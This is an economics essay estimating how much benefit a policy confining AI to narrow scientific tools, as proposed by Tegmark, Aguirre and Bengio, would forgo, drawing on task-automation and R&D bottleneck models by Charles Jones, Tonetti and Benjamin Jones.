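# How much benefit is lost by confining advanced AI to narrow scientific tools

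## What would a tools-only policy forbid, and what would it keep?

A tools-only policy would permit AI systems built for particular scientific jobs and forbid systems that can do almost any job by themselves. Several well-known researchers have argued for something like it in recent years. They fear that general-purpose systems acting on their own could escape human control, and they believe people can get most of the benefits they hope for from AI, especially medical cures, without building such systems. That belief is partly economic, and how plausible it looks depends on which systems the policy permits and which it forbids.

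Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the standard example of a system that a tools-only policy would keep. A biologist gives it a protein's amino acid sequence, and it predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape, which can take months to determine by experiment. The biologist decides which protein to study, whether to trust the prediction and what to do next, and someone else orders the chemicals and fills in the safety forms.

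The head of the same laboratory could ask a general agent to find out why an enzyme stops working above 50 degrees. The agent would read the literature, write the analysis code, run AlphaFold, compare suppliers' prices, order the reagents, book time on the sequencer, file the paperwork and report back. It could also do unrelated work, such as the accounts. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines one system serving several hospitals at once. It would read all the incoming patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, design treatments, manage clinical trials and arrange the staff rota. He adds that a crime syndicate could use the same abilities for blackmail.

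A narrow scientific tool is an AI system built for one research domain or task and operated by people. A general agent can do many kinds of work by itself over long periods, as an employee would. The welfare loss from a tools-only policy is what people miss by having the tools without safe general agents, including health and length of life as well as income.

### What the advocates promise

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sorts AI systems by three properties: domain intelligence (how good a system is at its task), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and autonomy (how far it acts without people). He is comfortable with systems that have one or two of these, such as AlphaFold or a self-driving car. He would prohibit superintelligence, which has all three, until the public accepts it and scientists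 can show that it is controllable.

Tegmark calls the permitted class "the 95% AI". According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a machine-written summary of his 2025 talk in Lisbon, the figure is the share of Americans who prefer such tools to superintelligence, not an estimate of the share of benefits that tools would deliver. He is confident that tools can bring safer roads, better healthcare, new drugs and new materials without superintelligence, but he gives no figure for these benefits. A year earlier, as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reported, he told the same conference that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do virtually any task better than people) was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He compared it to human cloning, which governments banned without losing vaccines. The comparison is better evidence that a ban is feasible than that little would be lost,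 because few people wanted cloning, while a great many want a machine that can do their paperwork.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) draws the line in nearly the same place. He wants governments to stop the development of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. His main instrument is a cap on the computing power used to train and run a system, which security features in the chips would help enforce. He would also make anyone who trains or operates a system with all three properties liable for any harm it causes, even if they were not careless, while developers of weaker systems would face only the ordinary rules on fault.

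Those caps would still allow a lot. *Engineering the future*, Aguirre's chapter on what to build instead, permits narrow systems of superhuman skill, general "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, and even general systems of human ability. He thinks we "may lose surprisingly little", because good tools would speed up the work of millions of scientists and people have barely begun to exploit the AI they have. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". If some great benefit turns out to need AGI, he argues, humanity can build it later, once somebody knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. The exceptions are the people who die of a curable disease during the wait. Their number depends on the length of the delay, which Aguirre doesn't estimate.

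The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, included a detailed "Tool AI" scenario in its AI Pathways project of August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with researchers and economists. In the scenario, which runs to 2035, advanced systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits that people associate with AGI. The institute offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction, so it is not evidence that the benefits would arrive.

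According to the text of the Foresight Institute's scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. In a comment beneath the announcement, a reader found this odd, having once surveyed an online forum on AI policy and found one vote in 39 for banning agents. The project team replied that the experts had seen tools as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and might have reacted differently to a future "locked in forever". Estimating the benefits lost to a ten-year wait is very different from estimating those lost to a permanent ban.

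*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain and predict. In its account, agency rests on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The paper argues that a system needs all three to create a serious risk of losing control, so taking away any one removes most of that risk. The Scientist AI has no goals, and its only affordance is to give answers.

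Research would then run in a loop. The system keeps many competing theories of the data, each with a probability, and proposes the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People carry out the experiments and feed the results back in, so each round has to wait for them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that science may not need agents at all, and that systems specialised in one field might be enough for now. Whether narrow systems can match general ones at science is an empirical question.

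Bengio has since moved some way towards agents. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he granted that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and said his next step was to turn the honest predictor into an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. In July his nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical safety case for the predictor. The announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), still presents the system as a research tool and a guardrail for other AI, but also confirms that LawZero is working on agentic extensions. If that work succeeds, a tools-only policy would be a stopgap, and the loss would be limited to the effects of some years' delay.

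Organised political support is for something milder than any of this. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people ranging from Bengio to Steve Bannon, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. For highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt, it asks only for independent review before development. In the accompanying poll, 69% of likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, but this doesn't show what they think of an agent that orders reagents.

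### Three restrictions that people run together

"Tools, not agents" can refer to quite different rules. A domain rule lists the fields in which AI may work, such as protein structure or drug design, and bars it from all others. An autonomy rule limits how much a system may do before a person must make a decision. A generality rule limits how many kinds of work one system can do, in whatever field. Here is what a strict version of each would do on its own.

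| System | Domain rule | Autonomy rule | Generality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | stays | stays | stays |
| Self-driving car | goes | goes | stays |
| Chatbot that answers any question but takes no action | goes, outside the listed sciences | stays | goes |
| Robot that chooses and runs its own drug experiments | stays | goes | stays |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | stays, for the listed sciences | stays | goes |
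| General agent running a laboratory | stays, if the science is on the list | goes | goes |

The domain rule would forbid self-driving cars but allow a general agent to run a laboratory, as long as the laboratory works on an approved subject. Anyone worried about loss of control would therefore need one of the other rules as well.

An autonomy rule would have to cover what people build around a model as well as the model itself, because a model that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion and warn against it. The rule would also stop the drug-discovery robot, although the same researchers think people might operate narrow agents of that sort safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough.

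*Position* (2023), a paper on how to grade progress towards AGI, rates performance, generality and autonomy separately, and gives AlphaFold the top grade for performance at a single task. A rule against generality would allow such systems, but it could block some ways of making them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that where a problem needs a broader approach, developers could distil narrow systems from a more general Scientist AI, which means training a small specialist on the larger system's output. Tegmark's plan has a powerful but untrusted AI write the tools, together with proofs that they meet their specifications. Both approaches require someone to be allowed to build the general system first.

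Tegmark and Aguirre would forbid only systems that combine all three properties at a high level, which would allow everything in the table except the last row. The strictest tools-only policy would keep AlphaFold and little else. It would forbid chatbots, driverless cars and coding assistants, which Tegmark and Aguirre would allow and many people would miss. Advocates of "tool AI" can therefore differ widely in what they ask the public to give up.

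### The economics, in one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year. It spends 20% of its budget on design (choosing molecules, writing code, analysing data) and 80% on bench work, including the ordering and form-filling around it. These percentages are the *cost shares*. Now suppose a narrow tool makes design ten times as productive and leaves bench work unchanged.

The gain depends on how easily extra design can make up for scarce bench work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0 the two go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes make no extra pairs. At σ = 0.5 the laboratory's output is

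100 ÷ (0.2/D + 0.8/B)

where D and B are the amounts of effective design and bench work, each equal to 1 at the start. Standard formulas of the same family give the other rows.

| σ | Design ×10 | Design ×100 | Design without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 122 | just under 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 158 | 251 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 205 | 784 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are *complements*, meaning both are essential and no amount of one can replace the other. Bench work is then the *bottleneck*, or weak link. With σ at 0.5, even a perfect design tool raises output by only a quarter. Design's share of costs also falls from 20% to about 2% after the first tenfold improvement, if each kind of work is paid what it adds at the margin. The next improvement therefore adds less to output.

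Suppose a general agent took over the ordering, scheduling and paperwork, and this doubled the rate of bench work. Output would rise to 167 even with no improvement in design, well above what a perfect design tool could achieve. With the tenfold improvement in design as well, it would rise to 238. The doubling is an invented figure, and people would still have to do the pipetting. But the example shows why the argument for general agents is strong. They can work on whichever task is the bottleneck, while a narrow tool improves only the task it was built for.

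*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. When the laboratory goes from 100 results to 122 with the same staff and equipment, its TFP rises by 22%. If it had instead added 22% more staff and equipment, output would have grown by the same amount but TFP would not have changed.

None of these quantities measures welfare. Suppose one of the extra results is a $500 pill that cures a disease hospitals now treat for $50,000. Spending on the disease falls by 99%, and GDP, the market value of what an economy produces, may dip until people spend the savings on something else. The patient has gained perhaps twenty years of life, which GDP does not count as a benefit. Conversely, agents that do office work could raise GDP a great deal without lengthening anyone's life.

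### The comparison, and what people already have

To estimate how much welfare a tools-only policy would lose, it helps to distinguish three futures. With *no further AI*, systems stay as they are in December 2026 and people go on using them. With *tools only*, narrow scientific tools keep improving and general agents disappear. With *safe general agents*, both improve and the agents do what people intend. The welfare loss is the difference between tools only and safe general agents, which RAND, an American research organisation, has compared directly. Tools only may well be much better than no further AI, as advocates of tool AI tend to emphasise, but that comparison doesn't measure how much people would give up. The agents are assumed to be safe so that the benefits can be estimated separately before anyone weighs them against the risk of catastrophe.

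Tools only might at first rank last among the three futures, rather than between the other two as one would expect, because general agents are already in wide use and the policy would take them away. Agents became widely used only recently. In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind the other abilities of AI systems, and that companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop". Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he had reversed himself and was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

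A ban in early 2025 would mostly have denied people things they had never had, whereas a ban now would switch off services that programmers and others use in their daily work. They would have to hire people to do what those services did or leave some of it undone. In the example, a laboratory that already had both its design tool and its agent would drop from 238 results a year to 122.

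## How much richer does an economy get when AI perfects only some of its tasks?

The laboratory calculation also applies to a whole economy. If the economy's tasks are complements, the gain from perfecting some of them depends on their cost share and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them and the other tasks.

Two Stanford economists have worked out the exact relation. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks which now take a share s of all spending, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

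(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

No real machine is infinitely productive, so the formula gives the most an economy could gain from improving only those tasks, with everything else unchanged.

### Where the formula comes from

Sort every task in the economy into two groups. AI will perfect the first group, whose output is P, and will leave the second alone, whose output is Q. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × P^((σ−1)/σ) + b × Q^((σ−1)/σ)

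where a and b are weights for the importance of each group. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the equation is the laboratory's sum of fractions in another form. Whenever σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, and a negative power of an enormous number is close to zero.

The next step brings in the cost shares. In competitive markets each group of tasks earns what it adds at the margin, so the second group's share of spending, 1−s, equals b × (Q/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). Now let P grow without limit. The first term of the equation vanishes, and the new level of output, Y′, is b^(σ/(σ−1)) × Q. Dividing by the old level and substituting the cost share for b gives

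Y′/Y = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The substitution is useful because nobody can observe a and b, while national accounts give at least a fair idea of s.

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, where the exponent in the formula is 1. The gain is 0.9% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti choose from published estimates, and only 6% even at σ = 0.75.

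Their other case comes close to a general agent without a body. They define cognitive work as anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and suppose that it earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. Infinite productivity at all of this work multiplies output by 1.19 at σ = 0.3 (they print 1.18), by 1.5 at 0.5 and by 3.38 at 0.75. The gain at 0.3 is small because a family with unlimited free legal, accounting and programming services still needs somebody to mend the roof. The gain at 0.75 is more than twelve times as large, so a forecast of the benefits depends largely on a guess about σ.

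Jones's later essay, in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses a larger share. It puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs and finds a gain of 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, a tighter bottleneck that happens to offset the larger share.

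### When the displaced workers do something else

These sums leave out something important. They hold Q fixed, which means that the lawyers, accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards.

Suppose a town has ten people making left shoes and ten making right shoes. If left shoes become free and their makers stay at home, the town produces no more pairs than before. If those ten retrain to make right shoes, it produces twice as many. Perfecting half of the work therefore doubles output once people can move, even in the extreme case where one task cannot substitute for the other at all (σ = 0).

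If the perfected tasks used a share s of all inputs, moving those inputs to the remaining tasks multiplies Q by 1/(1−s). This raises the exponent by one, from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ), and the cognitive case at σ = 0.3 rises from 1.19 to about 1.78. Jones and Tonetti don't make this calculation for cognitive work, but the same exponent appears in their appendix, where a fixed number of workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks as machines take over the others.

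In each table cell, the first figure is the rise in output if all other inputs stay where they are, and the second is the rise if the freed inputs move without friction. The 3% for research and development (R&D) is an assumed round number.

| Tasks that AI perfects | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 0.9% or 2.9% | 2.0% or 4.1% | 6.2% or 8.4% |
| R&D, 3% of costs | 1.3% or 4.4% | 3.1% or 6.3% | 9.6% or 13% |
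| Cognitive work, 33% of costs | 19% or 78% | 50% or 125% | 238% or 406% |

The second figures are too high for the first few years and possibly for much longer. They hold only if an accountant would be as productive on a building site as in an office, and if the freed inputs spread over all the remaining work, half of which machines do. If office workers could move only into jobs that people do now, and the stock of machines stayed fixed, the gain in the cognitive case at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 78%. Over a decade or two, firms could build more machines and close some of that gap.

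### Research as 3% of the economy

The middle row is the closest this framework comes to a tools-only policy. It is a generous version, because it assumes the tools perfect all of research, including physical tasks such as pipetting. Even so, at σ = 0.3 output rises by only 1.3%, or by 4.4% if the scientists find other work. An economy whose agents had perfected all cognitive work would be 17% richer than the tools-only economy if displaced workers did not find other work, and 71% richer if they did.

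Those comparisons treat research like a haircut, which benefits one person once, but millions of people can use a better battery design for decades without wearing it out. The cost share measures what society spends on finding the design and leaves out most of what the design is later worth. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this limitation in their January 2026 slides. Their calculation assumes no effect on the production of ideas, and its result is a one-time rise in the level of output.

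TFP in American private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950. If better scientific tools raised that to a hypothetical 1.7%, the extra output would exceed the 1.3% in the table within three years. It would reach about 10% after twenty years and 22% after forty.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, draw the same distinction with older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, which left output per hour permanently higher but growing no faster than before. They contrast it with the dynamo and the microscope, which represent two types of technology with longer-lasting effects on growth. AlphaFold is more like a microscope than a light bulb because it helps biologists make discoveries.

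*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines in one model two ways that new ideas also help produce further ideas. Advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The static sum leaves out both effects, not only for narrow tools but also for agents, which would do research too. The advantage narrow tools gain from including them therefore depends on how much the tools can speed up research while other parts of it stay slow.

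### What past machines achieved, and what a freeze would have cost

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over new tasks and how much depended on machines getting better at tasks they already did.

No statistical office counts automated tasks, so the two economists had ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, list many essential tasks and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over a little under 2% of the tasks people still did. Machines' productivity at a given task also grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

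In the counterfactual, machines improve at their historical pace but take over no new tasks after 1950. TFP growth falls from 1.2% a year to about 0.2%, a loss of 87%. The tasks machines already did become so cheap that their share of costs drops almost to zero, so making them even cheaper adds almost nothing. Output then depends on the tasks people do, and people get better at those slowly.

The loss is at least 57% of total factor productivity (TFP) growth if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, the loss is 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen. A freeze in 1987 would have eliminated half of later TFP growth in the software and retail industries, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

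The result depends more on ChatGPT's judgments than these ranges suggest. When Jones and Tonetti halve its estimate of the pace of automation, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They also assume that engineers in the frozen economy would have kept improving the same machines at the same rate. The exercise is decent evidence that automation's spread to new tasks mattered a great deal, but it only weakly supports the specific figure of 87.

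A strict tools-only policy resembles the paper's freeze on automation, because AI would keep improving at its permitted tasks but could not spread to the rest of the economy. The loss would build up gradually, since the permitted tasks would still account for a sizeable share of costs at first. As a rough guide, putting recent figures for the whole economy into the paper's formula for a single industry gives a loss of about 0.3 percentage points of annual growth after ten years of frozen automation and 0.9 points after thirty.

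But the machines that have spread automation across the economy since 1950 were mostly narrow. Firms automated one job at a time with a new device for each, such as a combine harvester for crops or a robot for welding car doors. A policy that banned only general agents would let them continue, in offices and warehouses as well as laboratories. For ordinary work, then, this history is a much stronger argument against limiting AI to certain fields than against limiting how general it can be, unless only a general system can do the tasks still left to people.

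### Two simulated futures

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2060, when income is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the other, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, and machines improve relative to people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe anything real at that point, but growth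 would be extraordinary well before then.

This second, hypothetical run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the long-run American average. The real economy has already grown less than the one in the run.

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they have. Their January draft had income 19% above trend in 2060, and their March draft had it 13% above. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni on 1 May, Jones (2026) showed 15%, and his fast scenario had growth of 13% a year by 2040. A fifth draft of the paper followed that month. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives the paper's σ as 0.5 in January, 0.3 in March and 0.2 in July. The forecast for 2060 has moved surprisingly little given such large changes in this central parameter, probably because Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the same history each time.

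The 13% measures only the acceleration in growth, not the full value of AI or the most that could be lost under a ban. The steady 2% baseline growth also depends on machines taking over new tasks, as the freeze exercise shows, so a policy that stopped that process would put some of this growth at risk too.

Neither run models a policy, and the model has no variable for generality. Income in 2040 is 3% above trend in the first run and 2.4 times trend in the second, but the model doesn't justify treating the first as a world of narrow tools and the second as a world of agents. Narrow machines did produce the pattern that the first run continues, but the computer industry also made its own rapid progress without general agents.

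### Agents face the same bottlenecks

If σ is low, narrow tools will run into bottlenecks, as people who want general agents often object, but general agents will too. An agent that does all the country's office work cannot lay a pipe by itself. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep doing for several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

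The formula shows how much output depends on this last stretch. With σ = 0.3 and today's output set at 1, it gives the following output levels.

| Share of today's costs that AI perfects | Output if other inputs stay put | Output if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

The lower rows of the right-hand column are unrealistic, because they would require nearly the whole workforce to move into kindergartens and electrical repair. In both columns, though, output grows much faster as the last tasks are perfected. If other inputs stay fixed, perfecting the first half of the economy's tasks raises output by 35%, while going from 95% to 99% of tasks doubles it.

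If σ is low, agents add only moderately to income until they and the robots they control can do nearly everything. If σ is close to 1, agents add a lot early on, but a good narrow tool is also worth far more than its cost share. So bottlenecks can't support claiming both that tools are nearly worthless and that agents will transform the economy within a few years. At any σ, agents have the same advantage over tools as in the laboratory, because they can move to whichever task is the bottleneck, provided they can do it.

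According to Jones's essay, the large gains come late because faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". In the simulation that continues past patterns, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people for ever. After that, growth explodes if every task is automated, but if 3% are left to people, it falls towards the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

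The loss from a tools-only policy may therefore start small and grow only later. The timing depends on the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor, who expects capable general-purpose robots by about 2030, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones adds that the dangers may come before the benefits. An economy with many essential links gains slowly from improving most of them, but somebody could damage it quickly by breaking one, for instance by using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system.

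This favours a temporary ban over a permanent one, but a temporary ban could still mean much lower incomes. Suppose a pause doesn't affect ordinary growth and only delays the acceleration. If AI continues past patterns, a twenty-year pause would leave people in 2060 with incomes 3% above trend instead of 13%. If the whole economy would otherwise have improved like computers, a pause of only ten years would leave people in 2050 with 2.4 times the trend income instead of 7.4 times.

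## How much faster can science go when AI does only part of the research?

The value of a scientific tool depends on how much it speeds up research as a whole, which depends on the work the tool doesn't do. Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the economy-wide formula) models this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He calculates how much more progress a laboratory or company gets from each research dollar as its machines improve.

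### A laboratory that can move its money

In the model, research is a long list of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can also do. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, and a laboratory uses one only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter θ (theta) that represents the strength of the bottlenecks.

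θ sets the kind of average that turns results on single tasks into overall progress. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and brilliance at one task makes up for failure at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count most. That corresponds to σ = 0.5 (in general, σ = 1/(1−θ)), and Benjamin Jones mostly uses this value, which he takes from his own earlier estimates. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed in April 2026, he imagined a cancer project whose tasks all have a productivity of one, and made half of them infinitely productive. The ordinary average would be infinite, but the harmonic average is only two.

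That leaves out the money saved on the perfected half, which doubles output again if the laboratory spends it on the remaining tasks. At θ = −1 this leads to a simple rule. Let u be the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI has not perfected. Progress can then speed up by a factor of at most

1/u²

One factor of 1/u comes from perfecting some of the tasks, and the other from moving their budget to the remaining tasks. In the laboratory that spends 80% of its budget on bench work, a perfect design tool would raise output to 125 results a year, and moving the design budget to the bench would raise it to 156.

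### Better machines for the same jobs

Wages take about two-thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD figures, and Benjamin Jones treats the other third as spending on machines. If every machine became infinitely good at the tasks it already does, u would be 2/3 and research would go 2.25 times as fast. Most of that gain would come from the first tenfold improvement in machines, which would make research 1.7 times as fast. A hundredfold improvement would make it 2.0 times as fast.

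But only some of these machines are computers. That third of the budget also pays for buildings, electricity and chemicals, and better software doesn't make a telescope cheaper. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes perfect at them, u is 5/6 and the limit falls to 1.44.

This second case is closer to a narrow tool that improves on software scientists already use. Most single tools would achieve less. One that perfected tasks costing 5% of the budget would speed up progress by at most 11%. If it lasted, though, a 1.44-fold speedup would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, which Benjamin Jones estimates would make people about fifty times richer over 150 years.

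### Taking over the researchers' tasks

AI can also take over work that people do now. In Benjamin Jones's main example, machines initially do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending, which implies that they are already four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. His formula gives these speed-ups at θ = −1.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Infinitely good |
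|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Better machines alone speed up science only modestly, and so does having machines take over more tasks. Infinitely good machines that take over no new tasks speed it up by a factor of 2.25, and machines of today's quality that take over 90% of people's tasks speed it up by a factor of 2.0. Infinitely good machines that also take over that 90% give a factor of 225, but this drops to 14 if the machines are only ten times as good as today's.

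The right-hand column also assumes that all research machines, such as telescopes and centrifuges, become perfect along with the AI. Benjamin Jones notes that the large multiples shrink if AI performs only some of the machine tasks, and the 1/u² rule gives the size of the drop. If half of machine spending goes on things AI can't improve, the limit falls from 4 to 2.25 when AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, and from 225 to 18 when it takes over 90%.

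Benjamin Jones counts AI as "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, since the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. Even infinitely good machines would have to take over about 53% of people's research tasks to achieve this. If AI can't help with half of the spending on machines, the share rises to about 78%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined millions of AI researchers as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At θ = −1, no number of them could speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks need a body or a laboratory.

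All these figures depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. In the next table, machines still account for a third of spending but are infinitely good. The top row uses the σ that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy in their March draft, and the bottom row uses the weaker bottleneck that Benjamin Jones tries as an alternative.

| σ (θ) | No human tasks taken over | 25% taken over | 90% taken over | Takeover needed for a tenfold speed-up |
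|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (−2.33) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 48 | 70% |
| 0.5 (−1) | 2.25 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
| 0.67 (−0.5) | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |

Some narrow tools don't belong in the first of those columns. AlphaFold often spares a biologist months of experiments, so it takes over people's tasks as well as improving a machine's. If a collection of such tools perfected a quarter of people's tasks and half of the machine tasks, research would go at most 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. General agents that took over three-quarters of people's tasks would raise the limit to 9. These shares are guesses, but the fourfold gap suggests how much speed a laboratory could lose by using only narrow tools when agents could do most of its work.

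The model includes how many tasks AI can do but not how general the AI is. A hundred narrow tools that together covered three-quarters of people's tasks would therefore speed up research as much as one agent that covered the same tasks. But researchers spend much of their day on small, irregular jobs, such as chasing a supplier or finding out why two datasets don't match, and few of these would justify building a separate tool.

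Nobody has good figures for the shares. Benjamin Jones proposes taking them from benchmarks that break real projects into parts. PaperBench, a 2025 test, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI system at the time scored 21%. That score is no guide to today's agents. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the capability of AI systems at such tasks doubles about every four months. Machine-learning research is also an easy case for AI, because all the work happens on a computer.

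### Thinking fields and experimental fields

The share of research that AI can't do varies greatly between sciences. Suppose, with invented figures, that thinking and computing make up 95% of the cost of mathematics, while a drug developer spends 60% of its budget on experiments and 20% on molecular design. An AI agent that did all the thinking perfectly could make mathematics 400 times as fast, but drug development only 2.8 times as fast. A narrow tool that perfected only molecular design would make drug development 1.6 times as fast. Drug development with the agent would therefore be less than twice as fast as with the tool, at least until the agent could do the experiments too.

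Benjamin Jones draws the same contrast without giving numbers, expecting superintelligence to multiply progress "enormously" in pure mathematics or software design, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. Oettl, an economist at Georgia Tech, attributes the difference to where testing happens. In software, AI can propose a design, run it and revise it thousands of times, all on a computer. In chip design, AI now lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but people still choose the architecture and a factory still has to make the chip. In drug discovery, AI has transformed the choice of molecules, and the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials.

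*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first. It also describes how agents that can't do lab work themselves could get experiments done. Biotechnology companies already pay contract research organisations to carry out single stages of a project, and similar firms could run experiments for AI scientists. An agent could hire several of them at once, compare their results and order the next round overnight, although cells would still take just as long to grow. With a narrow tool, a person would have to do this coordination.

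Some delays in research have little to do with thinking or lab work. In the blog post *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and that recruiting people for a study can take years. An AI agent could write the grant application in an afternoon, but the applicant would still have to wait for the review committee to meet.

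Agents have the most room to speed up mathematics, but a tools-only policy may sacrifice more benefit in other fields. A theorem-proving system works in one field and needs no laboratory, so it could take over nearly all the tasks of mathematics and still count as a narrow scientific tool, unless the policy also limited how long it could work without a person. Software is different because a program that writes and tests code by itself all night already has most of the abilities of a general agent.

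Benjamin Jones reports two points that the innovation economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) made in a comment on his paper. The first is that computers have vastly improved some central tasks in particle physics, yet people still perform a large share of the important ones. The second is that new tools can create new tasks for people. If so, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than the list of automated tasks grows, and a forecast of how much faster science will go will be too high if it is based on today's list. The same applies to agents, although an agent might be able to take on the new tasks as well.

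### AI as a search aid, with people making the judgements

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) instead assume that AI helps scientists search while scientists still make the decisions. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, generating a design and testing it. Their running example is a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team notices that no known molecule does this, works out what kind of molecule might, uses an AI model to propose candidates, and tests them one at a time. A better model raises the chance that each test succeeds.

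In Agrawal and colleagues' model, scientific productivity is the product of the productivities at the four stages, so making the design stage ten times as productive makes the whole process ten times as productive. Benjamin Jones's formula at θ = −1 gives a speed-up of only 1.3 for the same improvement if design takes 20% of the budget. Agrawal and colleagues also write that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back overall output. In their equation, however, a slow stage lowers the total without reducing the percentage gain from improving another stage, so the equation implies a larger benefit from narrow tools than their discussion does.

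The generous result rests on the simplifying assumption that only testing determines how many scientists a team needs. When a better model cuts the number of tests to a tenth, the team needs a tenth as many people, and the rest can form nine more teams. Output per scientist then rises tenfold if all nine find questions and ideas as good as the first team's, which they won't in a field that is short of good questions.

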